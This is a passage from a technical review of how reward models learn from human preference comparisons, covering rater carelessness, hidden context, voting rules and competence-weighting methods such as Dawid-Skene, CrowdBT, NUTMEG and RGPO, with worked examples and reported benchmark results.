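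If less able people make more random errors, they should look more cautious than others on the first list and less cautious on the second. Andersson and colleagues measured ability by how many of 20 visual puzzles people solved in ten minutes. The correlation between this score and the number of safe choices was −0.07 in the first experiment (P = 0.002) and +0.11 in the second (P < 0.001). Among the 905 people included in both analyses, the correlations were −0.12 and +0.08. A real link between ability and taste for risk should not change direction when the prizes change.

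These effects were small. A person one standard deviation higher in ability made at most 0.2 more or fewer safe choices out of ten. Andersson and colleagues also used a statistical model to estimate risk aversion and random error separately. When they assumed that everyone was equally prone to error, more able people seemed slightly less averse to risk (P < 0.1). When they allowed error to vary, this estimate halved and was no longer significant, while ability clearly predicted fewer errors. The change of sign between the two lists is stronger evidence than this drop, because the model's first estimate was barely distinguishable from zero.

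Some people may also have deliberately switched near the middle of whichever list they saw, which would produce a similar pattern. The distinction matters little for learning preferences, because neither random choices nor this habit shows how people feel about risk.

Carelessness pulls a rater's average scores towards the middle of the scale in the same way. Suppose that on reflection a rater would score a harmless request at 10 out of 100 for harm and a dangerous one at 90, but she places the slider at random 30% of the time. Her average scores will be 22 and 78. She will look stricter than careful raters in a dataset of mostly harmless requests, and more lenient in one of mostly dangerous requests. A gap in average harm ratings between consistent and inconsistent raters, like the one in PluriHarms, therefore does not necessarily reflect a difference in values.

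Another rater might give 22 to every harmless request and 78 to every dangerous one because he avoids the ends of the scale. His averages match the careless rater's, but he never scores a harmless request above a dangerous one. *PEBS* (2026) points out that some raters compress a 0–100 scale and others stretch it, and that a reward model trained on their pooled scores fits an average rater who matches no actual person.

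### What a reward model learns when something is hidden

Carelessness is one of many things that can affect a choice without appearing in the training data. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls these hidden context. The term covers who the rater is, which instructions they followed, what day it was and any slips they made. A standard reward model receives only the question and the answers, so it must combine choices made in different hidden contexts into one score.

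Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the resulting scores rank answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. For a set of N answers, the Borda count of answer *a* is:

BC(a) = (1/N) × the sum, over every answer b, of P(a over b)

This is the average probability that the answer wins a comparison with another answer from the set. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly from the set and a reward model flexible enough to give each answer any score.

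Take the earlier case of a user who has tested positive for a rare disease. Suppose raters compare three answers:

- Answer A wrongly puts the chance of disease at 95%.
- Answer B correctly puts it at about 2% and explains why.
- Answer C also says 2%, but gives no explanation.

Suppose 60% of raters misunderstand the statistics and rank A first, B second for its explanation, and C last. The other 40% rank B first, C second and A last. The table shows how often each answer wins. The averages leave out each answer's comparison with itself, but this omission doesn't affect the order.

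| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (wrong) | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B (right, explained) | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C (right, unexplained) | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model will score B highest because everyone prefers it to C, even though A beats both B and C in direct comparisons. If C had not been in the dataset, A, the wrong answer, would have won 60% of the comparisons and scored highest. Whether the reward model learns the majority's mistake can therefore depend on which other answers the developers included.

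Every voting rule can produce awkward results. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites Arrow's theorem, which shows that with three or more options no method of combining rankings can meet a short list of natural conditions for fairness and rationality. But developers who train a reward model may not know that they are using a voting rule, as people who use one normally would.

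### Strong preferences in the minority

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. The developers ask users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for students from low-income families. Most users come from richer families and would rather see something else, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out. This saves the majority a small inconvenience, but poorer students may never find out how they could afford college.

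Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and lose 1 unit of benefit when they see the information, while the other 20% gain 10. The average effect is a gain of 1.2, so a developer who wants to maximise average benefit should include the information. But if all users choose what is better for them, 80% of choices will go against including it. The choices would be the same if the lower-income users gained only 2, and then including the information would cause an average loss of 0.4. More generally, Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when hidden context affects choices, no method that uses only comparisons can always rank answers by average benefit, however many comparisons it has.

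More decisive raters would not solve this problem and can make it worse. Suppose users choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula, where a higher β means more decisive choices. With β = 3, the grant information wins only 24% of comparisons. With β = 0.3, it wins 53%, which is the right result if the aim is to maximize average benefit. At the lower β, richer students are close to indifferent and often choose the information anyway, while poorer students still choose it 95% of the time. Random variation in choices can therefore show how strongly people feel, as long as they choose less consistently when they care less.

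*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) studies the same problem in general. One person's repeated comparisons would reveal how strongly that person prefers each option, but a pooled dataset mixes choices from people with different preferences. The paper gives a formula for how badly a method based only on choices can do, even with unlimited data. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) use this formula in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. In the worst case, the best option provides at least 1.3 times the average benefit of the selected option when β is 2, and at least 5 times when β is 10. Results on typical datasets may be much better.

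### Which errors are harmless?

Siththaranjan and colleagues also identified a case in which hidden context does not harm the ranking. If it adds random noise to a rater's valuation of each answer, and the noise is independent and follows the same distribution for every answer, the reward model will still rank the answers by average benefit. Slips of attention may be fairly close to this kind of noise.

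Raters who ignore how rare a disease is will all lean towards an answer that overstates a patient's chance of having it, such as 95%. Their errors don't cancel out the way errors from inattention tend to, so a modest difference in numeracy could matter more than a large difference in attention, at least on questions that depend on a number.

An experiment by Siththaranjan and colleagues shows the effect of hidden context in real data. In a public dataset from Anthropic, raters judged about half the pairs by which answer was more helpful and the other half by which was less harmful. The researchers trained reward models on each half separately and on both together, without labels showing which instruction applied. They tested the models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and on ordinary pairs judged for helpfulness.

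| Training data | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model fell between the other two and scored the harmful answer higher on a quarter of the trick prompts. The hidden context here was the instruction, not competence, but the reward model could not detect the cause of the conflicting choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained models that output a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. The ranges showed that something was missing from the combined data, but they would look much the same whether raters had followed different instructions, held different values or made mistakes.

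### Careless or indifferent?

Choice probabilities depend only on the product of β and the reward gap, so low competence can look like indifference. A rater who picks A over B 62% of the time might have β = 0.5 and a reward gap of 1, which means she clearly prefers A but often fails to choose it. She might instead have β = 2 and a gap of 0.25, which means she chooses carefully but only slightly prefers A.

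In the example of the two groups who wanted opposite things, I assumed that both cared equally and that one chose more carefully, so a tie was the fair result. But the groups would make the same choices if everyone had β = 0.5 and the first group preferred A by 4 instead of 1. A would then be better by 1.5 on average and would deserve to win. We therefore can't tell from the choices alone whether A should win or tie.

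The same ambiguity can lead a reward model to undervalue whatever raters find hard to judge. Suppose that on reflection all raters value a correct statistic at 2 and a warm tone at 1, so they would prefer a correct but dry answer to a warm but wrong one. They judge tone well (β = 2) and statistics badly (β = 0.5). A model that assumes β = 1 will learn from pairs that differ only in accuracy that accuracy is worth 0.5 × 2 = 1. It will learn from pairs that differ only in tone that warmth is worth 2 × 1 = 2. It will then score the warm but wrong answer higher. Liu and colleagues warn in general terms that ignoring differences between raters can bias the estimated rewards. Here the bias arises even though all the raters are alike, because their competence depends on the question.

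### Extra information that helps

If all raters are known to share the same rewards, developers can at least compare their competence. When one rater picks A 88% of the time and another picks it 62% of the time, the first must have about four times the β of the second. Without the assumption of shared rewards, the second rater might instead care a quarter as much about the choice.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) estimates a shared reward together with a β that depends on facts about the rater, such as age or background. The method has to fix one part of the formula for β in advance, because otherwise doubling every β and halving every reward would fit the choices equally well.

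Asking each rater to rank three or more answers also helps. Suppose half of all raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. If each rater compares only one pair, every pair will split 50-50, as it would if everyone had tossed a coin. Full rankings would reveal the difference, because B would always come second, whereas random rankings would put it second only a third of the time. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that identifying hidden types of rater requires rankings of at least three answers.

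Response times offer another way to separate carelessness from indifference. Psychologists often describe a quick choice with the drift-diffusion model, in which evidence for the two options accumulates, with random fluctuations, until it reaches a threshold. If *v* is the strength of the preference and *b* is how much evidence the person requires before choosing, then:

P(A over B) = σ(2bv)

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with 2*b* in place of β. A hasty rater with *b* = 0.5 and *v* = 0.5 picks A 62% of the time, and so does a patient, nearly indifferent rater with *b* = 2 and *v* = 0.125. But the patient rater takes 16 times as long on average, so response times can tell the two apart. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes related work that uses response times to infer preferences with weaker assumptions about random error.

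Echenique and colleagues proved that choices and response times together can reveal the average preference of a group, even if every rater is anonymous and makes only one choice. They tested the method on 98 people who chose between a smaller payment now and a larger one later. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with the group's average preference, the method scored about 0.998, compared with 0.993 to 0.994 for choices alone. The improvement was consistent but small, because choices alone already scored close to 1.

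The proof requires everyone to have the same threshold, which rules out one of the main ways raters may differ in competence. If thresholds vary, the method's estimate converges to the lowest one in the group. Echenique and colleagues suggest grouping raters by something observable, such as the type of task, and estimating a threshold for each group. A numeracy score could serve the same purpose. Response times would still not reveal every error, because a rater who misreads a percentage may choose the wrong answer quickly, and the method would treat this as a strong preference.

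### Why behaviour alone is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that without further assumptions, no method can infer from a person's behaviour both what they want and where they go wrong. They explain behaviour using a reward, which describes what the person wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward. This is true even for an observer who can already predict everything the person will do, so observing more behaviour does not help.

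Consider again the rater who always picks the longer answer. At least four explanations fit:

- She wants long answers and chooses correctly.
- She wants short answers and always does the opposite of what she wants.
- She has no preference and picks long answers automatically.
- She wants accurate answers and uses length as a poor guide to accuracy.

Most people would find the last explanation plausible, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the obvious rule of preferring the simplest explanation would favour the other three. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and the planner. Any such program must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and the first three explanations need almost nothing more. The fourth needs a longer program because it must also specify what accuracy is and how length misleads her.

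A preference for simpler explanations also cannot rule out the reverse of a sensible one. It takes only a few extra symbols to change a description of a person who wants something and pursues it fairly well into a description of one who wants the opposite and pursues it equally badly. The Bradley-Terry formula has the same symmetry, since changing the sign of β and of every reward leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

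Armstrong and Mindermann's argument relies on program length, which depends on the programming language, and they offer only a conjecture, backed by informal arguments, that sensible explanations of human behaviour are more complex than the absurd ones. Their result also concerns what someone could infer without any assumptions about human reasoning, but everyone who trains a reward model makes some. Assuming that most raters pick the better answer more often than not is enough to rule out the reversed explanation.

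Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because they specify what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake, and they can't be learned from observation alone. Asking people to identify their own mistakes doesn't avoid the problem, since their answers can change with the order of the questions. But people often agree about when someone else is being irrational, which suggests they share many of these assumptions. More specific assumptions can also be useful. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) cites earlier work in which modelling people's systematic errors led to better estimates of their rewards. Such assumptions are easier to defend when a rater has misread a drug statistic than when two good answers differ only in style.

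## How can rater competence be estimated and used as a weight?

Weighting raters is easiest when every comparison has one right answer, raters make mistakes independently, and developers know how accurate each rater is. Real rating work rarely meets these conditions, although comparing two AI answers, one of which contains a planted factual error, comes fairly close. The solution to this simple case is still useful because many methods for weighting raters are attempts to apply it with less information.

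### When developers know how accurate raters are

Let p be a rater's accuracy, the probability that they pick the better answer, and suppose that A and B are equally likely to be better before anyone votes. If A is better, everyone who chose A was right and everyone who chose B was wrong. The probability of exactly these votes is then p multiplied across the A voters, times 1 − p multiplied across the B voters. If B is better, p and 1 − p change places. Dividing the first probability by the second leaves a factor of p/(1 − p) for each A voter and (1 − p)/p for each B voter. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, so A is more likely to be the better answer if:

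sum of log(p/(1 − p)) over A voters > sum of log(p/(1 − p)) over B voters

The best weight for each rater is therefore log(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds that the rater is right. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit the rule to Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush, who published it in 1982. Lloyd Shapley and Bernard Grofman also derived it in 1984.

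If three raters have accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, their majority vote is right 79.2% of the time. This is the sum of the probabilities that all three are right (0.324), that the first and exactly one of the others are right (0.432), and that only the first is wrong (0.036). The developers would do better to ask the best rater alone, who is right 90% of the time. Log-odds weighting leads to the same decision because it gives the best rater a weight of 2.20 and the others 0.41 each, so six of the weaker raters would have to agree to outvote her. Weaker raters still help in large numbers. With twenty of them alongside the best rater, the weighted vote is right about 92% of the time, compared with 86% for a simple majority.

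A rater with an accuracy of 0.5 gets a weight of zero, and one below 0.5 gets a negative weight. As *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) points out, a negative weight reverses the rater's vote.

In practice, developers have to estimate accuracy, for example from questions with known answers. A rater whose true accuracy is 80% will typically score between 71% and 89% on 20 such questions, so her weight would typically range from 0.9 to 2.1. A rater who gets five out of five right would receive an infinite weight. Berend and Kontorovich explain that no rule based on estimates is best for every set of true accuracies. A cautious option is to weight each rater by her estimated accuracy minus one half, which avoids infinite values but cannot take full advantage of a single outstanding rater. Another option is to start from a prior belief about raters' accuracy. If every accuracy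 seems equally plausible at first, five right answers out of five give the same weight as a known accuracy of 6/7, or 86%.

Independence is a harder assumption to relax. Six raters who all ignore how rare a disease is will make the same mistake, so their votes provide little more evidence than one vote. The formula would still let them outvote the best rater.

### Scoring raters without an answer key

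Questions with known answers are expensive to prepare, so developers might instead check each rater against another person. But that person makes mistakes too, a problem that *Towards Group Learning* (2022) examines. If a rater who is right 90% of the time is checked by someone who is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the two will agree on only 74% of two-way choices. Treating that agreement rate as the rater's accuracy lowers their log-odds weight from 2.20 to 1.05.

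Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate the right answers and the raters' errors together. They had medical records in mind, where several doctors may record different things about the same patient and nobody knows the truth. Their method works as follows:

1. Guess the right label for each item, usually by majority vote.
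2. Score each rater against these guesses.
3. Estimate the labels again, giving more weight to raters with better scores.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose five raters judge ten comparisons. On nine of them, Ana and Ben both side with the majority. On the tenth, they choose A and the other three choose B, so the method's first guess is B, the majority answer. Against these first guesses, Ana and Ben are right nine times out of ten, and suppose the others are right six times each. Ana and Ben now have a combined weight of 4.39, against 1.22 for the other three, which gives A a 96% probability of being the right answer to the tenth comparison. When the method scores everyone again, Ana and Ben's estimated accuracy is close to 100% and the others' is close to 50%, so Ana and Ben decide almost every label from then on.

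The two raters may deserve their influence because they read carefully, but they would also gain it if both always picked the longer answer. The method cannot tell these cases apart because it treats the labels that best explain the pattern of agreement as correct. Adding some comparisons with known answers would help distinguish them.

The full method estimates a table for each rater, giving the probability of each response for each true label. Suppose a rater marks all harmful requests as harmful, but also 40% of harmless ones. If this rater calls a request harmless, it must be harmless, but a "harmful" label only multiplies the odds that the request is harmful by 2.5.

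These methods require several people to rate the same items. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* gives the example of a group of anaesthetists assessing the same patients. Preference data often lack this overlap. In PRISM, most comparisons have only one rater because participants wrote their own messages.

### A separate β for each rater

The Bradley-Terry model can work with less overlap between raters. A reward model trained on many people's choices can score answers that only one person has seen, so developers can compare that person's choices with the scores.

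The log-odds rule extends to this setting if each rater has their own β. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the log odds that a rater picks the better answer equal β times the reward gap, so the best weights on any one pair are proportional to β. β has a similar effect in training. When the reward model scores two answers equally, a choice by a rater with β = 2 moves the scores four times as far as a choice by a rater with β = 0.5.

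Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, took a slightly different approach, known as CrowdBT. Each rater has a number η between 0 and 1, which enters the formula like this:

P(A over B) = η σ(r_A − r_B) + (1 − η) σ(r_B − r_A)

A rater with η = 1 follows the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula, one with η = 0.5 chooses at random, and one with η = 0 tends to pick the worse answer. The effects of η and β differ more clearly in easy comparisons. When the reward gap is 1, a rater with β = 0.5 picks the better answer 62% of the time and a rater with η = 0.8 picks it 64% of the time. When the gap is 4, the first rater picks it 88% of the time and the second 79%. A low β therefore fits a rater who misses fine distinctions, while a low η fits one who sometimes clicks without reading and makes mistakes even when the better answer is obvious.

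Later methods differ mainly in how they estimate each rater's competence. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) compares several methods that give each rater a precision parameter, which works much like β. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) adds a prior belief about rater quality, which should prevent extreme estimates for raters who have made few comparisons. In all of these methods, a choice counts as correct if it agrees with the shared rewards, and developers have to fix the scale of either the rewards or β.

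CrowdBT can waste the work of raters with a simple bias. According to *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues, 2019), a rater who favours the answer on the left may end up with η near 0.5, and CrowdBT then ignores all their choices. The paper's model instead assumes that a rater sometimes judges the answers and otherwise reacts to irrelevant features such as position on the screen.

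Suppose a rater clicks on the left answer without reading 40% of the time and judges perfectly the rest of the time. Every choice of a right-hand answer is then correct, but only 71% of the choices of left-hand answers are. A model that records position can therefore give more weight to right-hand choices. But developers have to list the irrelevant features beforehand, which is easy for position and difficult for length, because extra length sometimes makes an answer better.

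### How a consistent minority comes to look incompetent

Judging competence by agreement works worst when raters want different things. Suppose eight raters like a plain style and two like a warm one. Each has a 90% chance of picking the answer they would favour on reflection. In half of the pairs, one answer contains an obvious mistake and everyone would prefer the other. In the other half, both answers are correct and differ only in warmth, so the two groups prefer opposite answers.

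A method that assumes one right answer per pair will treat the majority's preference as correct. The table shows how often each rater would agree with the majority and includes, for comparison, a rater who chooses by coin toss.

| Rater | Pairs with a mistake | Pairs that differ in warmth | Overall | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers plain answers | 90% | 90% | 90% | 2.20 |
| Prefers warm answers | 90% | 10% | 50% | 0 |
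| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The two raters who like warm answers are just as competent as the other eight, but they get the same weight as the coin-tosser. The reward model therefore loses their sound judgments of factual mistakes along with their views on style. Weighting also widens the reward gap in favor of plain answers. When every vote counts equally, plain answers win 74% of the comparisons that differ in warmth, which implies a gap of 1.05. After weighting, they win 90%, and the gap roughly doubles to 2.20.

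If the dataset contained only pairs that differ in warmth, the two raters would agree with the majority 10% of the time and get a weight of −2.20. Each of their votes for a warm answer would then count as evidence for the plain answer.

Asking raters the same question twice would reveal the problem, since these raters would repeat their answer 82% of the time and the coin-tosser only 50%. But neither Dawid and Skene's method nor CrowdBT requires repeated questions.

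The minority may also be right. In the earlier rare disease example, 60% of raters preferred the wrong answer. On questions like that one, where numeracy should help most, a method based on agreement would rate the people who understood the statistics as the least competent and give them the lowest weights.

### A separate truth for each group

Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, try to separate careless raters from groups that truly disagree. Their method allows each item to have one right label per group of raters, rather than one overall. Each rater gives their group's label with some probability, which measures their competence. Otherwise they answer out of habit, for example by clicking "harmful" most of the time, and match their group only by chance. The method estimates the groups' labels and the raters' competence together.

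In the example above, it would compare each person who likes warm answers with others who do, instead of with the majority. With enough such people, the estimates of their competence could approach the true values.

Ivey and colleagues tested this with 150 simulated raters, a fifth of them in a minority group, and five ratings for each of 500 items. The correlation between estimated and true competence was 0.81, compared with 0.58 for MACE, an older method that assumes a single right label. The simulated raters behaved as the tested method assumes, so the result shows how well it works under favourable conditions.

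Recovering a small group's labels takes many ratings per item. If a fifth of the raters belong to the minority and each item is rated by five raters chosen at random, about a third of the items will have no minority rater. In further simulations, five ratings per item were enough to recover 92% of a group's labels when the group made up 30% of raters. For a group that made up 10%, it would take more than 15 ratings per item.

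Developers also have to group raters, typically by age, gender, race or education. If raters who prefer warm answers are spread across these groups, they will be a minority in each one and will still look careless. This may be why NUTMEG's labels improved predictions of how polite people found a text but not of how offensive they found it. Ivey and colleagues suggest that developers could group raters by their behaviour instead, but have not tested this.

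A more basic limitation is that NUTMEG, although it can separate random error from systematic disagreement, cannot distinguish disagreement that comes from values from disagreement that comes from a misunderstanding. If developers grouped raters by numeracy, and the less numerate group consistently misread the disease statistics, NUTMEG would record the misreading as that group's true label.

### Competence in one subject but not another

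A single number per rater also hides how reliability varies by subject. *The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) gives each rater a β that depends on the comparison. A doctor might have a high β for medical answers and a low one for computer code. The expertise problem is to find out which raters are reliable on which subjects and to choose whom to ask accordingly.

Daniels-Koch and Freedman simulated four raters, each an expert in a different region of a simple control task. When the most expert rater answered each question, a simulated walking figure earned an average score of 890, compared with 259 when a random rater answered. On a second task, balancing a pole on a cart, the scores were 756 and 396, but they varied widely across the five runs. These gains are an upper limit because the researchers gave the program every rater's true β, which they acknowledge developers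 could not look up for real people.

Some comparisons also require expertise that no single rater has. If one answer is strong on the medicine and the other on the law, neither a doctor nor a lawyer may be able to say which is better overall.

*Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) estimates this kind of β from real ratings. Liu, Shi and Sun sorted PRISM's raters into 14 groups and its questions into 22 topics, then estimated a shared reward model and a β for each combination of group and topic. With 42,306 comparisons and 308 combinations, each β is based on fewer than 140 comparisons on average. To fix the scale, they set β to 1 for every group on the first topic. This assumes all groups are equally competent on that topic, although fixing a single value would have been enough. Because each β applies to a whole group, a careless rater gets the same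 β as a careful one with a similar background.

In the example with warm answers, estimating β separately for each topic would give the minority's judgments of factual mistakes full weight again. But their estimated β on questions of style would be negative, or zero if the method does not allow negative values.

### Choosing whom to ask

Once developers have estimates of β, they can use them to choose which ratings to collect next. Liu and colleagues' method calculates which combination of comparison and rater would most reduce the overall uncertainty about the reward model, collects that rating, updates the model and repeats.

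The best choice is not always the rater with the highest β. If β is known, the information that one choice gives about the size of a reward gap is:

β² × P × (1 − P)

Here P is the probability that the rater picks the better answer. When two answers are nearly equal, P is about one half for everyone, and a rater with β = 2 provides 16 times as much information as one with β = 0.5. When the gap is 4, the rater with β = 0.5 provides about 20 times as much information as the rater with β = 2, because the latter picks the better answer almost every time and those choices reveal little about the size of the gap. For any given gap, the most informative rater is one who picks the better answer about 92% of the time.

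Liu and colleagues infer that developers should not ask only lawyers about legal questions. Their proof doesn't quite support this, because it assumes that less expert raters make random errors, which become rarer as the difference in quality between the answers grows. A layperson who trusts a confident but wrong legal answer does not fit this assumption.

*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) also accounts for the cost of querying raters. In its framework, called a hidden utility bandit, a program repeatedly chooses between acting on the information it has and paying a particular rater for another comparison. The program plans several steps ahead, so it queries a rater only when the answer is likely to change its actions.

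In one example, a program recommends conferences to a student and can ask three professors which kinds of paper are more relevant. The professors have β values of 0, 0.01 and 50. The third always identifies the more relevant kind, but never reveals how much more relevant it is. The second professor's frequent mistakes contain this information, but estimating a difference to within one point on the ten-point scale would take about 40,000 comparisons.

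Freedman and colleagues tested their method on simulated professors and on a simulated vaccine trial in which Covid tests took the place of raters. They assume that all raters share the same values and differ only in reliability and cost. They also warn that estimates of β could correlate with education or cultural background, in which case the program would seldom select raters from some groups.

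### Using what developers know about the raters and answers

Developers could also set β from outside information instead of agreement. In *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* (2024), Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan adjust the Bradley-Terry model for how well a rater's choices are likely to match their true preferences, given what the rater knows and can judge. This could be estimated from how long the rater took or from a language model's rating of the comparison's difficulty. A numeracy score could be added for comparisons that depend on a number.

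Lowering β in this way makes a reward model infer larger reward gaps from the same choices. This is the right correction when raters can recognise accuracy but often miss it, and it is consistent with the finding that the reward models scored factual accuracy more highly.

The same correction increases the error when most raters are wrong. If 60% choose the answer with the wrong statistic, that answer scores 0.41 higher than the other with β = 1 and 0.81 higher with β = 0.5. The correction assumes that errors are random, but raters who share a misunderstanding tend to make the same error.

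*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* deals with shared errors by making β depend on which answer the rater chose. A language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a known cognitive bias, such as ignoring how rare a disease is. The formula is:

β = σ(k(θ − D))

The threshold θ sets how suspicious a choice must look to lower β, and k sets how sharply β falls. Suppose θ is 0.5 and k is 10. Three raters choose an answer that looks biased (D = 0.8) and one chooses the sound answer (D = 0.2). The first three choices each get a β of about 0.05 and the fourth gets about 0.95, so the reward model learns to prefer the sound answer even though only one of the four raters chose it.

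This is more a weighting scheme than a description of how people choose, since the probabilities of the two choices no longer add up to 1. The AI judge now determines what counts as correct. If it misclassifies a sound answer as biased, it can overturn a correct majority as easily as an incorrect one.

The experiments used simulated rather than human choices, on test questions that psychologists and other researchers had designed to provoke particular biases. The larger set of questions also required 20 labelled examples of each bias to find and correct the cases where the judge had the direction of the bias backwards. The method brought large improvements for biases that the judge could recognise and almost none for the others. It is easiest to justify for errors like the conjunction fallacy, where logic determines the right answer. No such test exists for a preference for warmth, and a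 judge that treated it as a bias would remove the influence of the same two raters as before.

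## Do screening and weighting raters produce better models?

Testing whether a weighting method helps in practice requires real ratings, because simulations can only show that it works when its assumptions hold. At least two research groups have trained language models on real ratings weighted by each rater's estimated reliability. Their models usually scored higher than models trained on unweighted ratings, but it is much less clear that differences in rater competence were the reason. No published study appears to have given raters an ability test and then compared models trained on the choices of those who passed with models trained on the choices of those who failed.

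### Reliability scores for real raters

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) used two public datasets in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*. MultiPref has 10,461 comparisons by 227 people. Two ordinary crowd workers and two experts judged each comparison. According to *ResponseRank*, the experts had graduate degrees in the relevant subject. HelpSteer2 has 11,824 comparisons with up to six judgments each.

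The RGPO method first uses Dawid and Skene's procedure to estimate raters' errors and the correct labels jointly. There are three possible labels: A is better, B is better, or a tie. RGPO discards every comparison whose most probable label is a tie. A rater's reliability score is the average of their estimated accuracy on the three labels, so someone who answers at random would score about 0.33. The mean score was 0.646 on MultiPref, where most raters scored between 0.5 and 0.8. On HelpSteer2 the mean was 0.617, and scores ranged from 0.479 to 0.699.

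These scores are a rough guide to competence. A rater who always picks the better answer but never calls a tie gets only 0.67, because ties count for a third of the score. Most of the scores below 0.4 on MultiPref came from raters who had judged very few comparisons.

HelpSteer2 does not identify its raters, so Huang and colleagues treated the first judgment in every comparison as one rater's work, the second as another's, and so on. They argue that these positions contain useful information because the first three had higher average scores than the others. But this could reflect the order in which the judgments were stored, and we can't learn anything about individual raters from the HelpSteer2 figures.

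RGPO also gives each remaining comparison a weight in training:

weight = (tanh(1 − H) + 1) / 2

H measures how evenly the votes for A and B are split, from 0 for a unanimous vote to 1 for an even split. Each vote counts in proportion to the rater's reliability score. With four equally reliable raters, a unanimous comparison gets a weight of 0.88, a 3–1 split gets 0.59 and a 2–2 split gets 0.50.

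Reliability hardly affects this weight. If the two raters on one side of a 2–2 split have reliability scores of 0.8 and the two on the other side have scores of 0.5, the weight rises only from 0.50 to 0.52. Four unreliable raters who agree get the same weight (0.88) as four reliable ones. RGPO's first step uses estimates of competence, but its second mostly rewards agreement.

### Gains and losses

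Huang and colleagues added RGPO to direct preference optimisation (DPO) and to two variants of it, SimPO and IPO. They trained two small language models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and tested them on AlpacaEval 2 (805 instructions) and Arena-Hard (500 difficult requests). In both benchmarks, an AI judge compares the model's answers with those of an older version of GPT-4. AlpacaEval 2 also reports a score adjusted for answer length.

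The table shows how many percentage points RGPO added to each win rate.

| Dataset and model | Method | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-adjusted | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, Llama | DPO | +1.2 | +2.8 | +2.9 |
| | SimPO | +0.7 | +2.8 | +1.5 |
| | IPO | +0.8 | +0.9 | +1.2 |
| MultiPref, Qwen | DPO | +1.4 | +1.1 | −1.1 |
| | SimPO | +16.3 | +7.0 | +2.4 |
| | IPO | +1.2 | +1.3 | −0.4 |
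| HelpSteer2, Llama | DPO | +0.5 | +3.0 | +1.7 |
| | SimPO | +13.3 | +11.7 | +20.0 |
| | IPO | +1.3 | +0.1 | +1.8 |
| HelpSteer2, Qwen | DPO | −0.5 | +2.1 | +2.1 |
| | SimPO | +8.1 | +7.5 | +8.2 |
| | IPO | −0.6 | +0.6 | +2.1 |

Of the 36 results, 32 improved. Fifteen of the improvements were statistically significant, and ten of those involved SimPO. Outside SimPO, the changes ranged from a loss of 1.1 points to a gain of 3.0.

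RGPO's largest gain over SimPO mostly came from recovering performance that the model had lost in SimPO training. Llama won 36.9% of its Arena-Hard comparisons before any of this training, 6.1% after training on HelpSteer2 with SimPO, and 26.1% with RGPO. All three Qwen models trained on HelpSteer2 with RGPO also had lower AlpacaEval scores than the original Qwen. RGPO is less fragile than SimPO, but a developer in this position would do better to leave the original model unchanged.

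### Better raters or fewer comparisons?

RGPO changes the training data in several ways at once, so Huang and colleagues tested its two steps separately, using Llama, DPO and MultiPref. They also tried the simpler alternative of removing judgments that raters had marked as unconfident or as guesses.

| Training method | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-adjusted | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted votes | 39.5% | 35.6% | 43.7% |
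| Full RGPO | 40.7% | 38.3% | 46.6% |
| Reliability estimates only | 40.1% | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Agreement weights only | 39.0% | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| Unconfident judgments removed | 38.7% | 36.1% | 45.2% |

The agreement weights did not help on their own, since two of the three scores fell below those for unweighted votes. Most of the gain came with the reliability estimates. That gain may not come from identifying better raters, because the reliability step also discards many more comparisons. Training leaves out ties, and RGPO labelled 29.0% of MultiPref comparisons as ties, compared with 12.3% under unweighted voting. On HelpSteer2 the share rose from 11.7% to 31.9%. The MultiPref training set shrank by 19%, from 9,177 comparisons to 7,424. Training time fell by almost the same percentage, so the smaller training set probably accounts for all of the greater efficiency that Huang and colleagues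 report.

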